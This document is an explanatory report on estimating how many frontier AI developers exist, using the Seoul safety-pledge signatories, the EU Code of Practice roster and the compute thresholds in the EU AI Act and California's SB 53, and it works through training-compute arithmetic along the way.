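# Counting frontier AI developers from safety-pledge signatories and legal thresholds

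## What the lists are and what a count needs from them

A frontier AI developer is generally understood to be an organisation that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The number of these organisations matters to anyone who has to write rules for them, inspect them or negotiate with them, yet no government or international body counts them. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks the growth of AI, came fairly close. For *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) searched benchmarks, model repositories and news in 15 languages besides English, and found 81 large models. They wrote that how many organisations were capable of building such models was a useful question, but outside the scope of their work.

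People who want the number therefore tend to take it from a list of organisations made for another purpose. There are four obvious candidates. The first is the group of companies that agreed to a set of voluntary pledges. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 companies did so at the summit in May 2024 and others joined later. The second is the signatories of the EU's code of practice, which is a voluntary way of showing compliance with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists them by name. The third is the companies that have extra duties under the Act itself because their general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have the necessary capabilities once its training has taken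 more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The fourth is the "large frontier developers" that have the heaviest duties under California's SB 53, a transparency law of September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these are developers of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations whose revenue, with affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

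An official page lists the pledge's signatories. No authority has published the names of the companies that meet either of the two legal definitions, so anyone who wants them must derive a roster by testing each company against the wording.

Both kinds of list are appealing because a government has apparently already decided which companies matter. Brookings' commentary *What is California's AI safety law?* shows how counting from them can go wrong. It puts roughly five to eight companies under SB 53, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but says in the same paragraph that no current model meets the 10^26 threshold. Both claims could be true only if those companies had started larger training runs, which the law also covers, and Brookings offers no evidence that they had. The commentary also treats the revenue test as a separate way of coming under the law, but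 a company has to pass the compute test as well. The count looks more like a list of rich AI companies than the result of applying the statute.

### What a census has to settle

A census counts every member of a population. Before starting one, someone has to define the population, choose the unit (what counts as one member), fix a date, and write a rule for deciding whom to include.

The population is the group one wants to count, and the rule is the test that stands in for it. The two are easy to confuse, but EU law keeps them separate. Its systemic-risk category is for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that this level will move as the best models improve. The 10^25 threshold stays fixed until the Commission amends it. A company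 whose model crosses the threshold may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, and if the Commission agrees, the model leaves the category. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The number of models above 10^25 can therefore differ from the number of systemic-risk models.

A count also depends on its date. SB 53 uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company can join the California list on 1 January because of last year's sales, without having trained anything new. The compute half of the definition has no time limit. It covers any developer that "has trained" a large enough model, including one that stopped training years ago. Signatory lists also lag, and the Commission warns that some signatures take time to appear on its page.

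Where a roster and the population differ, the errors run in two directions. Undercoverage means that organisations which belong in the count are not on the roster. Overcoverage means that the roster has organisations on it which do not belong in the count. Suppose the population is every organisation that has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. Meta has done so, by its own account, but its name was not among the signatories of the EU code in September 2026, so a count of those signatories misses it. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi is the opposite case. It was one of the 16 Seoul signatories, and its biggest known model at the time, Falcon-180B, had taken about 3.8 × 10^24 operations by Rahman and colleagues' estimate, well short of the line. (Lower the line to 10^24 and the institute belongs after all, which is a reminder that neither error exists until someone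 has fixed the population.)

The two errors can also cancel out. A list of 20 names that omits five real members and includes five non-members still gives the right total. Matching totals are therefore weak evidence that either list is accurate, and checking the lists requires comparing the names.

### Training compute

Both legal definitions, and most outside attempts at a count, rely on training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, used to predict the next piece of a text. During training, a computer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens (a word or part of a word), compares each prediction with what actually follows, and adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction a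 little better.

FLOP is a total number of operations, while the similar abbreviation FLOPS is a speed, measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that rate for a week, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

For most purposes nobody has to watch the chips, because a short formula gives a good approximation:

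training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation* derives the 6 by counting operations. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, adding another 4. If the developer runs through the same text more than once, its tokens are counted again on each pass.

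Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a convenient test because Meta published all the figures. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta's Llama Team, 2024) reports the same figure. The table lists it among the legal thresholds, with the number of A100 chips needed to do the same work in a week at full rated speed.

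| Training compute (FLOP) | What sits there | A100 chips for one week |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Commission's working threshold for a "general-purpose" model | about 530 |
| 3.8 × 10^24 | Falcon-180B | about 20,000 |
| 10^25 | EU presumption of high-impact capabilities | about 53,000 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1 405B | about 200,000 |
| 10^26 | Compute threshold in SB 53 | about 530,000 |

Training runs reach only 30 to 50 per cent of chips' rated speed, according to Epoch AI, so a real run would need two to three times as many chips. Llama 3.1's training compute was nearly four times the EU threshold and over a third of California's threshold of 10^26, more than a year before California passed its law. Brookings's claim that 10^26 is several orders of magnitude above current training runs therefore cannot be right.

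In a mixture-of-experts model, a common design, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and the formula should count only those active ones. For example, a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active at a time, trained on as many tokens as Llama 3.1, would come to about 4.7 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold. Using the advertised trillion instead would give 9.4 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model's developer above the threshold.

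Definitions also differ on which computation to count. SB 53 counts the original run and any later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on narrower material), reinforcement learning or other material modification. The European Commission also counts the generation of private synthetic training data, even data the developer threw away, but not the computation used to train a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learned from. In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed counting only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually added around 1 per cent to it, and at most about 14 per cent in the large cases they knew of. Epoch AI has since described frontier labs as focusing more on reinforcement learning, so the later stages may no longer be small enough to ignore. The choice of definition does not matter for a model far from a threshold, but it can decide whether a developer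 counts when its model is just below one.

### Three ways onto a roster

A company can sign something, it can meet a legal definition, or outsiders can estimate that it has passed a certain level of compute.

Signatures are the easiest evidence to check, but they show only that a company accepted a text, not what it trains. The UK government describes the Seoul signatories as "leading AI organisations" and gives no figure. Any provider of a general-purpose model may sign the EU code, and the Commission's indicative test for such a model starts at 10^23 FLOP, so a signatory may be working at a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. A missing signature is even weaker evidence, because the company may train no large models, or it may be a large developer that disliked the wording and prefers to show compliance with the Act by other means, as the law permits.

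A legal definition is a better starting point for a census because it applies whether or not a company wants to be on the list. But mostly only the company knows the facts needed to apply it. In the EU, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold. The notification includes an estimate of the compute, which should be accurate to within 30 per cent. Outsiders don't have this estimate. California's legislature seems to have recognised the problem, because it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

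A company's legal status, even when known with certainty, shows only whether it meets the law's criteria. The EU AI Act's duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, so a company that trained a very large model but kept it off that market would have no duties under the Act, and a count based on the Act would omit it.

Outside estimates can cover that company. They produce a compute-based count, the number of organisations estimated to have trained a model above a stated amount of compute. Where a developer publishes a model's parameters and training tokens, analysts can estimate its compute with little more than multiplication. Where it publishes nothing, they use reports about its chips, or infer from benchmark scores how much compute the model would have needed. Epoch AI grades the results: a "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth nine times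 out of ten, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. A speculative estimate of 3 × 10^25 is therefore compatible with anything from about 10^24 to 9 × 10^26, a range that contains both legal thresholds.

Developers sometimes correct what others publish about their models' training compute. Willison (2025) reproduces a note by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. After Mollick published a piece on new models, Anthropic contacted him to say that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model. Such corrections are useful, but companies choose whether to make them. Outsiders also can't estimate the compute of models they don't know about. Rahman and colleagues point out that labs may train large models without announcing them, and that nobody knows how many have gone unnoticed. Missing these models makes a compute-based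 count too low, while overestimating compute makes it too high, and these errors may not cancel out.

### Whose name to count

The choice of unit causes practical trouble, as Google shows. DeepMind began as a separate London laboratory, belonged to Google for years, and merged with the Google Brain team in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. The EU code's signatory list has "Google", while Brookings and a table from Epoch AI have "Google DeepMind". Combining these sources and removing only exact duplicates will therefore count one developer twice. The sources also differ on location. The Epoch AI table, which gives Google DeepMind as the developer of Gemini 3 Pro, places it in the United Kingdom, whereas Rahman and colleagues had classed the merged lab's models as multinational. Rahman and colleagues also ranked Google and DeepMind separately among the five organisations with the most large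 models, so a count by research lab falls by one in 2023 because of the merger, even though neither lab stopped training models.

A count can use the legal entity, the corporate group or the research lab as its unit. SB 53 mixes these. It defines a developer as a "person" who trains the model, but its revenue test includes every affiliate, meaning anyone who controls that person, is controlled by it or shares an owner with it. A small lab can therefore meet the test on its group's revenue. Compute doesn't follow these boundaries neatly either, since Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's total. The corporate group is the safest unit for a headcount, with the lab noted beside it, because Google then appears under one name whichever label a source has used. However, two independent labs under one owner would count once.

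Fine-tuning also raises the question of whose compute to count. Suppose a law firm downloads Llama 3.1 405B and trains it further on its own contracts, using 10^23 FLOP. The finished model took more than 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, nearly all of it used by Meta. Epoch AI includes the compute of a pretrained base model in a model's total, which is reasonable in a database of models, but anyone who sorts that total by organisation could count the law firm as a frontier developer. The European Commission's rough guide is that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the entire systemic-risk threshold and over a hundred times what the law firm used. If the original figure is unknown and the company cannot estimate it,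 the Commission uses a third of the relevant threshold instead.

SB 53 is less explicit. It includes modifications that a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model" but does not say whether that model may be another company's. However, it defines a frontier developer by the computing power "the person has used", which suggests counting the company's own use.

Some companies do not even fine-tune a model. Rahman and colleagues found that the writing services YouChat and rytr ran on OpenAI's GPT models, but they could not tell whether Salesforce's EinsteinGPT ran on an OpenAI model or a custom one. A census that credits each organisation only with compute it used itself, or paid someone to use on its behalf, will exclude the law firm and the writing services. It cannot classify EinsteinGPT until Salesforce or OpenAI discloses which model the product runs on.

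## Reading the Seoul commitments as a list

The Seoul list has twenty names. Sixteen organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu from China. Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI and NVIDIA joined later. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported their names when the British government updated its page on 7 February 2025, three days before the follow-up summit in Paris. The government had not changed the page again by June 2026, and it has never removed a name.

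Anyone using the list has to check the names as well as the date, because companies can rename themselves. Zhipu, for example, now calls itself Z.ai. Asia Business Daily's *"Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'* describes a second Seoul pledge, on responsible AI, that companies signed on 22 May. Naver, Samsung, OpenAI and Google took part, along with Kakao, SK Telecom, KT, LG AI Research and Salesforce. The last five are not on the frontier list, so merging the two lists would add at least five names.

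### What the signatories promised

The signatories' main promise was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. A safety framework is a company's written policy on how it will recognise that a model has become dangerous and what it will do then. The text released by the UK government has eight numbered commitments, most of which cover what this policy should contain. Each company is to assess its models' risks before deployment and, as appropriate, during training. It has to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it will keep risks below them, and say what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, it must not develop or deploy the model. The remaining commitments cover responsibilities and resources inside the company, and what it tells the public and governments.

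According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, the commitments were inspired by frameworks of this kind that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. So three of the sixteen signatories had already done most of what the main promise required.

The definition of "frontier AI" at the end of the text matters most for a headcount. It covers highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and it gives no compute figure. Every commitment about models applies only to frontier models, so these commitments cover what a company will do if it has one. A company without one can sign in good faith, and its only immediate duty is to write the framework.

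### How organisations came to be on the list

The UK and South Korean governments seem to have asked the companies to sign. *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the UK government's press release for the opening day, says the two countries "secured" the commitments from 16 companies that "represent the most significant AI technology companies around the world", but gives no criterion for significance. It describes the agreement as building on earlier ones from the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, with more signatories, so some of the names probably came from that round.

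Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the creators of the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit because they thought an agreement without them would be of limited use. Only Zhipu signed at that point. The roster is therefore a list of organisations that accepted an invitation, and Singer does not name the ones that declined. The four later additions are also hard to explain, because the UK technology ministry did not respond to MLex's request for comment.

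Model size doesn't explain the choices very well either. Samsung is on the frontier list and LG AI Research is not, although LG AI Research develops its own EXAONE language models and took part in the other pledge a day later. Geography may have mattered. The press release emphasizes the range of countries represented, and a summit host has an obvious interest in including companies from several continents. But this is a guess about motive that the documents neither confirm nor rule out.

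### What the twenty were doing in 2024

The list is easier to judge when the organisations are sorted by what they did. One workable rule is to first separate out those that had trained a model with clearly more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, then divide the rest by whether models were their main work or they mainly sold something else.

Six names pass the first step. Meta does so on its own figures for Llama 3.1 405B. For Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which did not publish theirs, outside estimates put the largest models above the line. The sixth is NVIDIA, which is a surprise, because MLex describes it as principally a hardware developer, and most people would file it under chips. But in June 2024 NVIDIA released Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters that it had trained on 9 trillion tokens:

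6 × (340 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Eight more signatories mainly built models, but their models were smaller or had training compute too uncertain to place them above the line. These were 01.AI, Cohere, Inflection, Magic, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. MLex describes 01.AI as a specialist in open-source language models, MiniMax as a maker of multimodal models and character-based chatbots, and Magic as a Californian company trying to reach artificial general intelligence by automating research and coding. Inflection had put its last model of 2023 at about 10^25 FLOP, which is the line itself, but most of its staff had left for Microsoft two months before it signed in Seoul.

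The remaining six companies (Amazon, G42, IBM, Microsoft, Naver and Samsung) made most of their money from cloud computing, software, search, devices or other services. All six also trained models, so this grouping is a judgement about their main business, and one could argue for classifying Naver or G42 differently.

On this sorting, six of the twenty signatories had clearly trained a very large model. A generous count might add Amazon, Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu, which were either close to the EU's threshold or secretive, for a total of ten. On either count, at least half of the signatories were below the threshold in the year most of them signed.

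### Who delivered a framework

One way to narrow the list is to keep only the companies that did what they had promised. The most useful tally comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated in December of that year, lists twelve companies with a published policy: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. All twelve are among the twenty Seoul signatories, so the two counts can be compared directly.

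The other eight are in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices. METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks. These two cases probably explain why other papers disagree about the number of defaulters. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says that eight of the twenty signatories failed to honour the commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names only the six that published nothing.

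Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the French non-profit SaferAI, also scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table lists the frameworks' overall scores beside METR's record.

| Organisation | Work in 2024 | Framework, per METR | Score from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Very large models | Published | 34% |
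| Google | Very large models | Published | 20% |
| Meta | Very large models | Published | 21% |
| NVIDIA (joined later) | Very large models, mainly chips | Published | 16% |
| OpenAI | Very large models | Published | 33% |
| xAI | Very large models | Published | 16% |
| 01.AI (joined later) | Smaller or uncertain | None | – |
| Cohere | Smaller or uncertain | Published | 8% |
| Inflection AI | Smaller or uncertain | None | – |
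| Magic (joined later) | Smaller or uncertain | Published | 11% |
| MiniMax (joined later) | Smaller or uncertain | None | – |
| Mistral AI | Smaller or uncertain | None | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Smaller or uncertain | None | – |
| Zhipu | Smaller or uncertain | None | – |
| Amazon | Mainly other business | Published | 18% |
| G42 | Mainly other business | Published | 24% |
| IBM | Mainly other business | Narrower document | – |
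| Microsoft | Mainly other business | Published | 18% |
| Naver | Mainly other business | Published | 10% |
| Samsung | Mainly other business | Narrower document | – |

The scores are low partly because the authors deliberately chose a standard that the industry does not yet meet. They also measure only what a company wrote down, so G42's third place, ahead of Google DeepMind, is little evidence about the two companies' models. The authors disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. The spread is the useful finding here, because frameworks that score 8% and 34% both count as "published".

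### When and how strictly to count

The number of companies that delivered depends on when someone checks and what they count as delivering. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen a few days after the deadline. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fulfilled every component of the promise, and it gave six of those ten the lowest grade. The other six companies had delivered in full, half the number METR counted ten months later. The counts differ partly because the Midas Project assessed content while METR required only a published policy, and partly because companies had more time before METR's count. xAI, for example, released its final framework in August 2025, six months late, and according to Stelling and colleagues it had removed specific capability thresholds that were in the draft.

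METR's analysis allows a stricter test because it records which elements each policy contains. Under the Seoul commitments, companies agree to set thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot bring below them. Nine of the twelve policies have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. Only six have all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

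This shorter list identifies frontier developers less well than the twelve. It drops xAI and NVIDIA, which had trained models above 10^25 FLOP, and keeps G42. It leaves out Amazon and xAI because METR found no conditions for halting development in their policies, and NVIDIA because it has neither thresholds nor conditions for halting deployment. These criteria have little to do with how large a model a company can train, so although applying them more strictly gives a better record of who kept the promise, it makes the list a less accurate guide to who is at the frontier.

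The strict list may not have lasted, either. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases making them depend on what competitors do. Companies often rewrite these documents. In November 2026, METR's index listed version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the fifth since February. All four companies still count as having published a framework, but a count based on halting conditions would need rechecking.

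### The Future of Life Institute's indicator

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades leading AI companies about twice a year. Its index covers 37 indicators, and one of them is whether a company signed the Seoul commitments and carried them out. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies. Seven had signed, and five of those had published a framework:

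| Company | Signed | Framework, per the Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Published, substantially implemented |
| Meta | Yes | Published, substantially implemented |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Published, implementation in progress |
| OpenAI | Yes | Published, implementation in progress |
| xAI | Yes | Published, implementation in progress |
| Mistral | Yes | Not published |
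| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | Not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | – |
| DeepSeek | No | – |

The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which included a question about how far it had implemented its framework. Five companies replied. A panel of seven experts then graded each company on six broad domains, using the indicators as evidence and weighting them as they saw fit. The Seoul indicator has no separate grade, and nobody can tell from the results how much it affected the grades.

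The survey makes the indicator more informative than METR's tally, but it also includes the companies' opinions of themselves. Anthropic and Meta both chose "substantially implemented". Google DeepMind chose "fully implemented", yet the table given to the panel lists its framework as still in progress, and the index does not explain the difference. Z.ai's entry has changed since the previous edition, in late 2025, when the Future of Life Institute listed its framework as published, contradicting METR. In the 2026 survey, Z.ai answered that it had not published an official framework, so METR's version looks right.

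This is also the best evidence for updating METR's tally. Mistral and Zhipu still had no published framework in June 2026. The institute did not assess 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax or the Technology Innovation Institute. Twelve therefore remains the best-supported figure for the end of 2026, though it may be slightly too low.

### Whether "signed and published" is the better roster

Cutting the list from twenty names to the twelve that had published a framework improves it by one measure. The shorter list keeps all six organisations that had clearly trained very large models by the end of 2024, and their share rises from 30 to 50 per cent. If the four uncertain cases are counted too, the improvement is smaller. Ten of the twenty names would then belong, and seven of the twelve, because the cut removes Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu.

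Leaving Inflection out of the count matters little, because its staff left before the summit. Leaving out Mistral and Zhipu is more serious. The Future of Life Institute included both in its 2026 index, for which it selected companies by their position on Arena, a public leaderboard of models, and their continued investment in frontier systems. Mistral may have been included partly because the institute also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. That rule doesn't explain Zhipu's inclusion, since Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek already represented Asia. Excluding Zhipu from a 2026 count because it has not published a policy document would be a clear mistake.

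A company may also have a framework it hasn't published. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, which, according to Stelling and colleagues, requires signatories to supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. If Mistral has supplied one, outsiders can't see it, and a test based on publication would count Mistral as having none.

The first table gives a further reason for caution. Six of the eight organisations in the middle group had published nothing, whereas four of the six that mainly sold other things had published a framework. So the filter removes most of the specialist model builders outside the top group and keeps Amazon, G42, Microsoft and Naver. Large companies with legal and policy departments may find such documents easier to produce. California's SB 53 now also requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, so some companies that publish one are meeting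 a legal duty as well as keeping their promise.

It makes more sense to keep all twenty as candidates, check what each has trained, and record any published framework in a separate column. Whether a company has published one is useful information about its conduct, but it doesn't show whether the company has trained a frontier model, or any model at all. Both versions of the list omit developers that never signed. Stelling and colleagues name Alibaba and DeepSeek as companies that neither joined the commitments nor published a framework, and the Future of Life Institute included both among the nine companies it graded.

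## Reading the EU Code of Practice as a list

Companies have a more practical reason to sign the EU's code of practice than they had to sign in Seoul, because the code helps them comply with a law. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The code came out on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply. The Commission gained the power to enforce those rules in August 2026 for new models, and gains it in August 2027 for models already on the market. Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of annual turnover, whichever is higher.

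The rules bind a company whether or not it signs the code. A company that signs chooses the code as its way of showing that it complies. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to do so.

### Who may sign and what they get

The European Commission says any provider or "potential future provider" of a general-purpose AI model may sign, so a company can join the list before it has trained one. Someone with the authority to bind the company emails a completed form to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. There is no deadline, and a signatory can withdraw at any time.

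In return, the Commission focuses on whether the signatory follows the code. A company that doesn't sign has to report its own measures to the AI Office and is expected to explain how they meet the Act's requirements, for instance by comparing them with the code's. It may also face more requests for information and access to its models. The benefits of signing are at least as attractive to a small company without a compliance department as to Google, and the small company also gets its name next to Google's on an official page.

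According to the same FAQ, the Commission lists the signatures of "those signatories that agree", so the public list may omit some companies that signed, even when it is up to date. A count based on the list could therefore be too low.

### The three chapters

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. The first two apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. Under the transparency chapter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, signatories keep their model documentation up to date and give relevant information to companies that want to build the models into their own products. The Commission supplies a form for this. The copyright chapter requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Kennedys, a law firm, explains that signatories also agree to collect only lawfully accessible text and images from the web, and to avoid sites that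 courts or public authorities have recognised as large-scale infringers.

The third chapter, Safety and Security, is the most relevant to frontier developers because it applies to providers of systemic-risk models, the category with the 10^25 FLOP threshold. These signatories have to identify the severe risks a model could pose, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and hold the model back if it exceeds that level. Before release, they send the AI Office a report justifying their decision. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of this chapter wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

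A signature does not show that a company is at the frontier, because two of the three chapters apply to every general-purpose model. Counting only companies that signed the safety chapter does not fix this, because a provider with no systemic-risk model, and no plans for one, may still sign that chapter and name the ordinary models it will apply the measures to. The Commission's page also doesn't show which chapters most signatories signed. The exception is xAI, which signed only the safety chapter.

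### The roster in September 2026

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories, plus xAI, which had signed only one chapter. The names were the same in August. The total had fallen from 29 in February, mainly because eight little-known organisations no longer appeared, so anyone using the list later will need to check the current version.

The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content is a separate code with a similar name. About 190 organisations have signed it, according to the European Commission, but its signatories do not belong in this count.

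The table sorts the 22 names by what the companies do. The first two rows use 10^25 FLOP as a rough threshold, and the others describe a company's main activity.

| Group | Signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Have clearly trained very large models | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI (safety chapter only) | 4 |
| May have trained very large models | Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI | 3 |
| Sell AI or software to businesses | Cohere, IBM, ServiceNow, WRITER | 4 |
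| European companies with their own, mostly smaller, language models | Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Pleias | 6 |
| Specialise in generating images | Black Forest Labs, Bria AI | 2 |
| Little public information about their models | AI Studio Delta, Dweve, Open Hippo | 3 |

Four of the 22 names, or 18 per cent, clearly belong in a count of frontier developers. Adding the three uncertain companies raises the share to 32 per cent. The corresponding shares for the Seoul list were 30 and 50 per cent. The other 15 names on the EU list are probably overcoverage. The drafters' assumption also implies some overcoverage, because even if there were 15 systemic-risk providers and all of them had signed, seven names would be left over.

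Some of the 15 are far from the frontier. Pleias is a French start-up that trains small language models on public-domain and openly licensed text. The largest model in its first family, released in December 2024, has 3 billion parameters. To reach 10^25 FLOP, a model of that size would have to be trained on about 560 trillion tokens, roughly 35 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

LINAGORA, a French open-source software company, led the development of Lucie-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters that went through about 3 trillion tokens in training:

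6 × (7 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

This is just above the threshold for a general-purpose model in the Commission's guidelines, and about 80 times below the systemic-risk threshold. LINAGORA is therefore a natural signatory of the transparency and copyright chapters, but this model does not make it a frontier developer. Open Hippo is harder to place because there is little public information about it. A census should mark it as unknown, though it is unlikely to be a frontier developer.

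Some unfamiliar signatories may still belong in the count, however. Domyn, an Italian company formerly called iGenius, has announced a model with 355 billion parameters. A model of that size passes 10^25 FLOP after about 4.7 trillion tokens, less than a third of what Llama 3.1 used, so anyone counting developers has to find out how much training Domyn did itself. Small size doesn't rule a company out either. The safety chapter lets small and medium-sized enterprises report in less detail, so its drafters evidently thought a small company might have a systemic-risk model.

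Summaries can make the list look like a better count of frontier developers than it is. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a briefing on EU digital rules, reported 29 signatories in February and said they represented most providers of the most advanced models on the EU market. It noted that Meta and Chinese developers were missing. The description may well be right, but a list can include most of the advanced providers and still consist mainly of other companies. As a count of frontier developers, 29 is several times too high.

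### The Signatory Taskforce

One way to find the serious developers might be to see which signatories help run the code. On 2 February 2026 the AI Office announced a Signatory Taskforce, where signatories discuss how to apply the code. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model developers see EU launch task force*, reported that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had joined and that the group had first met the previous Friday.

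Membership of the group is a poor filter for frontier developers because there is no test of model size or capability. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, explains that the AI Office chairs the group and that its members are the signatories that choose to join. Members can comment on draft guidance, exchange views on technical developments and share research. The group must meet at least once a year.

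*EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) reports that, according to the Commission, most signatories had joined the Taskforce. There were 29 signatories at the time, so "most" means at least 15. Even if all seven companies in the first two rows of the table were members, at least eight other members came from further down the list, so the Taskforce had more members outside the plausible frontier group than inside it.

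The AI Office publishes the members' names in the group's rulebook, the Vademecum. The list helps identify companies that want a say in how the AI Office interprets the code. But a small company may want this as much as a large one, and a frontier developer may prefer to deal with the AI Office privately. Companies that never signed the code cannot be members.

The agenda of the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, does not show which signatories are near the frontier. The group discussed how to monitor models after release, and clauses that allow a developer to go further with a risky model because a competitor has already done so, which is a problem for companies near the frontier. However, CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* shows that the meeting also covered what signatories must tell copyright holders about their web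 crawlers, the programs that collect training data. A company that makes an image generator would have good reason to attend for that item. CADE's summary does not name the companies that spoke, so outsiders can't tell from it who came for which item.

### Published safety frameworks

A safety framework is better evidence, because the code requires one only from providers covered by the safety chapter. A company must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

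The public has a much weaker right to see it. Signatories have to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company does not have to publish even the summary if all its models are "similarly safe or safer models", which roughly means that they are no riskier than a reference model already judged safe. A developer can therefore have a systemic-risk model, comply fully with the code and publish nothing.

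In practice, the test has to rely on any framework a company has published, whatever the reason. METR's December 2025 tally lists twelve companies with a published policy, and seven of them are on the September 2026 roster: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. All four clear cases remain, and their share rises from 18 per cent of the full list to 57 per cent of these seven. If Amazon and Microsoft also count as frontier developers, Cohere is the only one of the seven that doesn't.

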